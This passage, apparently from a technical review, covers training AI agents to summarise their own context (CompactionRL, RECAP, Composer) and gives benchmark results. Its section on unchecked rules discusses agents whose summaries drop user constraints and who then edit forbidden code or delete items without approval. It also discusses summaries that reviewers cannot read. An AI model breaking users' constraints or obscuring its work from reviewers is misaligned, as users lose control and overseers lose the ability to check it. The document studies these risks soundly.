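Before training, Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of summariser matters. They kept GLM-4.7-Flash as the agent and had different models write the summaries. On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B (an average of 1.13 compactions per run), 50.5% with its own (1.08) and 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B (1.01). The gap between the best and worst summariser is only 13 tasks, so its exact size is uncertain, but it is large given that the agent's context was summarised only about once per run.

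The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved after training, averaged over three evaluations in which the harness compacted the context. The third column of figures gives results for training that let the model practise working from its summaries but did not reward or penalise the summaries themselves.

| Model and benchmark | No training | Trained without compaction | Trained with compaction, except summaries | CompactionRL |
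|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 50.5 | 48.2 | 54.5 | 56.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.5 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 20.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | 59.8 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 66.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21.3 | 23.6 | 21.7 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain came from training the models to work from summaries. Training them to write the summaries added less than two points, which for the larger model is within the variation between evaluations. On Terminal-Bench, nearly all of the gain came from training the models to write the summaries.

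Training a model without compaction can make it worse at working with compacted context. After such training, GLM-4.7-Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.3% to 52.5% when it worked in a single window, but fell from 50.5% to 48.2% when the harness compacted its context.

Performance depended heavily on the details of credit assignment. GLM-4.5-Air trained with SUPO's method scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified, only two points above the untrained model. CompactionRL scored 60.0% without the equal weighting of tokens and 63.0% without the correction for time.

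Li and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air with a 160,000-token window and no compaction. It solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and 22.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, fewer than the CompactionRL agent solved with an 80,000-token window. However, the CompactionRL agent could fill four windows, or 320,000 tokens in total, so the comparison doesn't show that a trained summary is better than the full history.

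The trained agent compacted less often and made fewer tool calls than the untrained one, and its summaries grew longer and more detailed. When training excluded the summaries, they became shorter. Keeping the last two turns word for word made little difference, as the agent scored 66.0% without them. The test provides little evidence about long chains of compactions, because the agent reached 65.3% with at most one compaction per run and gained only another point when allowed three.

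### How RECAP scores a summary sooner

*RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a training signal that doesn't depend on the end of the run. Its principle is that a good summary leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary, and the training program calculates how likely the agent would have been to write the same tokens with the original context.

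If a token has probability *p* after the summary and *q* with the original context, its distortion is ln(*p*/*q*). Suppose a summary doesn't mention that the agent has already read a file, and the agent starts writing a command to open it again. If the command's first token has a probability of 0.5 after the summary but 0.05 with the original context, its distortion is ln 10, or about 2.3. A token that is equally likely in both cases has a distortion of zero. The average distortion over the tokens the agent might write is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

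Training then aims to maximise

task success − *λ* × distortion

where *λ* sets the weight of the second term (0.1 for web search and 0.03 for coding). A summary gets less credit if more distortion follows it. Each later token also gets its own credit of ln(*q*/*p*), which is −2.3 in the example, so the agent learns to act after a compaction as it would have with the original context. The method needs no extra runs, because the program only rescores tokens that the agent has already written.

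Jiang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with a 32,000-token window and up to three compactions per run. The original task prompt and the latest turn stayed in the context word for word. The tasks were 150 search questions from BrowseComp-Plus and all 500 coding issues in SWE-bench Verified. In the last two columns, the first figure is for search and the second for coding.

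| Training signal | Search accuracy | Coding accuracy | Tool calls per run | Average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 45.8% | Not given | Not given |
| Task success | 58.2% | 46.8% | 23.4 / 158.9 | 1,146 / 966 |
| Task success and credit for summaries | 56.7% | 47.9% | 23.5 / 180.3 | 1,788 / 917 |
| Task success and credit for later actions | 60.3% | 47.1% | 21.2 / 142.3 | 468 / 557 |
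| All three (RECAP) | 62.8% | 51.1% | 19.9 / 145.6 | 709 / 1,003 |

The credit for summaries did little on its own and made the search summaries much longer. It helped only when combined with the credit for later actions. Both papers therefore suggest that a model has to learn to use summaries as well as write them.

RECAP scored almost as high as a model trained and tested with a 128,000-token window and no compaction, which reached 63.8% in search and 55.5% in coding. Its advantage over training on task success alone was larger with a 16,000-token window, where the agent had to compact more often.

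The size of the gain is uncertain. In search, the 4.6-point gain amounts to about seven questions, and the standard deviation between evaluations was 3.9 points. In coding, the result depended on *λ*. Two of the four values that Jiang and colleagues tried gave 46.3% and 46.5%, slightly below the score from training on task success alone. They chose the best value on a separate set of 100 tasks, where it beat the runner-up by one task.

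RECAP and CompactionRL have not been tested on the same model, so it is unclear which works better. Both papers also rely on SWE-bench Verified. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark after finding that leading models could reproduce correct solutions from memory. An agent that remembers the solution needs a good summary less, so the benchmark may understate the effect of training.

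Other methods use different training signals. *MaxIM* (2026) adds rewards based on information theory at each step. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model's summary cites the turns that mattered most, and training checks these citations against the outcomes of other runs before giving the cited turns more weight. *ECHO* (2026) replaces the summary with up to eight selected earlier turns and the latest three, and uses the same selection to decide which turns get credit.

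### What developers report about their own models

Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, to summarise its own context. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush explain that every token in a run, including those in the summaries, gets the final reward. They compared the trained summaries with those produced using a carefully tuned prompt on hard software tasks from Cursor's own benchmark, with compaction at 40,000 and 80,000 tokens.

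The tuned prompt was thousands of tokens long and produced summaries of more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens. Cassano and Rush report that the summaries Composer was trained to write halved the error caused by compaction. They don't define this error or say whether the agent had any practice with the longer summaries, so part of the advantage may come from the agent's familiarity with its own format.

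Shorter summaries also save money. At Fable 5.2's prices, compacting a 120,000-token context to a 20,000-token fixed start and a 1,000-token summary recovers its cost after about 4 calls. With a 5,000-token summary, it takes about 14 calls. But training does not always make summaries shorter. In CompactionRL, they grew longer. RECAP's summaries were shorter than those from training for task success in search tasks, but slightly longer in coding tasks.

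OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the company's first model "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows", and reports that it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours. The announcement doesn't explain the training. The model beat its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex, by 4 to 14 points on three coding benchmarks, but it also had an updated base model and a higher reasoning setting, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training for compaction contributed. Z.AI uses CompactionRL to train its 750-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2, but Li and colleagues give no results for that model.

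OpenAI has since added a way to avoid repeated summaries. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that each compaction can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. In Codex, Astra can instead keep notes across context windows and search the earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

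### Rules that the score does not check

If the score measures only task success, training does not reward a summary for keeping a side constraint. Two runs that pass the tests get the same score, even if one edited a module the user had put off limits. Training could even discourage obedience, because an agent that waits for approval will fail the task if the environment has no user to give it. These are inferences from how the scoring works. None of these studies measured whether training changes how many side constraints the summaries keep.

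Li and colleagues made the closest measurement. They had Claude Opus 5 rate summaries from 79 coding tasks from 0 to 5 on five items, including how well they kept the task's requirements, constraints and acceptance criteria. On this item, summaries averaged 4.00 with CompactionRL and 3.67 with a model trained without compaction. The average over all five items was 0.22 higher with CompactionRL (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.42). But these requirements describe the code the agent had to produce, so the tests that determine the task score probably check many of them. The result doesn't show how well summaries keep a rule such as "ask before deleting".

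Training on task success should help a model preserve constraints that affect the result. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs with untrained summaries and found that 15 followed a summary entry that changed the meaning of the task. This training would penalise such summaries. However, in the GrepMem experiments, training a summarising agent on correct answers alone lowered its accuracy on research tasks.

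RECAP's second signal could protect some rules that the score ignores. In the inbox reconstruction, the agents deleted nothing before compaction, so a deletion would probably have been unlikely with the original context. If a summary dropped the rule and the agent then deleted an email, the distortion would be high and the summary would lose credit. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, and their method has limits that would weaken the effect:

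- It measures distortion only until the next compaction, so a summary loses no credit for dropping a rule that matters later.
- At the second compaction, the "original" context already contains the first summary, so a rule that the first one dropped is missing from both sides of the comparison.
- It teaches the agent to imitate its own behaviour with the original context, and agents with long contexts often ignore rules anyway.

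A more direct approach would be to include side constraints in the training tasks and lower the score when the agent breaks them. Cursor already adds rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as leaving to-do items unfinished. It doesn't mention a reward for keeping a user's constraints through a compaction.

Developers can also preserve the user's words, regardless of what the model has learned to keep. In an example from OpenAI's API reference, the compacted context contains the user's message word for word, followed by the encrypted item.

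### Use by other models and by reviewers

Some evidence suggests that one model can work from another's summaries. Wu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter summariser on more than 9,000 examples written by gpt-oss-120b and used it with search agents of three sizes, though all three agents belonged to the same family. In a test Li and colleagues ran before training, GLM-4.7-Flash did better with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B than with its own.

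Neither case settles the question for a model that learned to write and read its own summaries, as in CompactionRL, RECAP and Composer. Such a model might learn to leave out information that it can infer but another model might need. None of these studies tested a jointly trained summariser with a different agent.

They didn't measure readability for people either. Cassano and Rush publish one of Composer's summaries, which reduces more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. It is easy to follow, with headings for the user's goal, the work done, the errors and the remaining problems. It also shows that the agent had rewritten part of a program the user supplied, which a reviewer might want to question. Reviewers can't check OpenAI's items this way because they are encrypted.

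Rewarding a model only for task success does not ensure that its summaries stay readable. Cursor saw a related change while training Composer, which began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments. The company watches for such habits and sometimes adds a reward to correct them.
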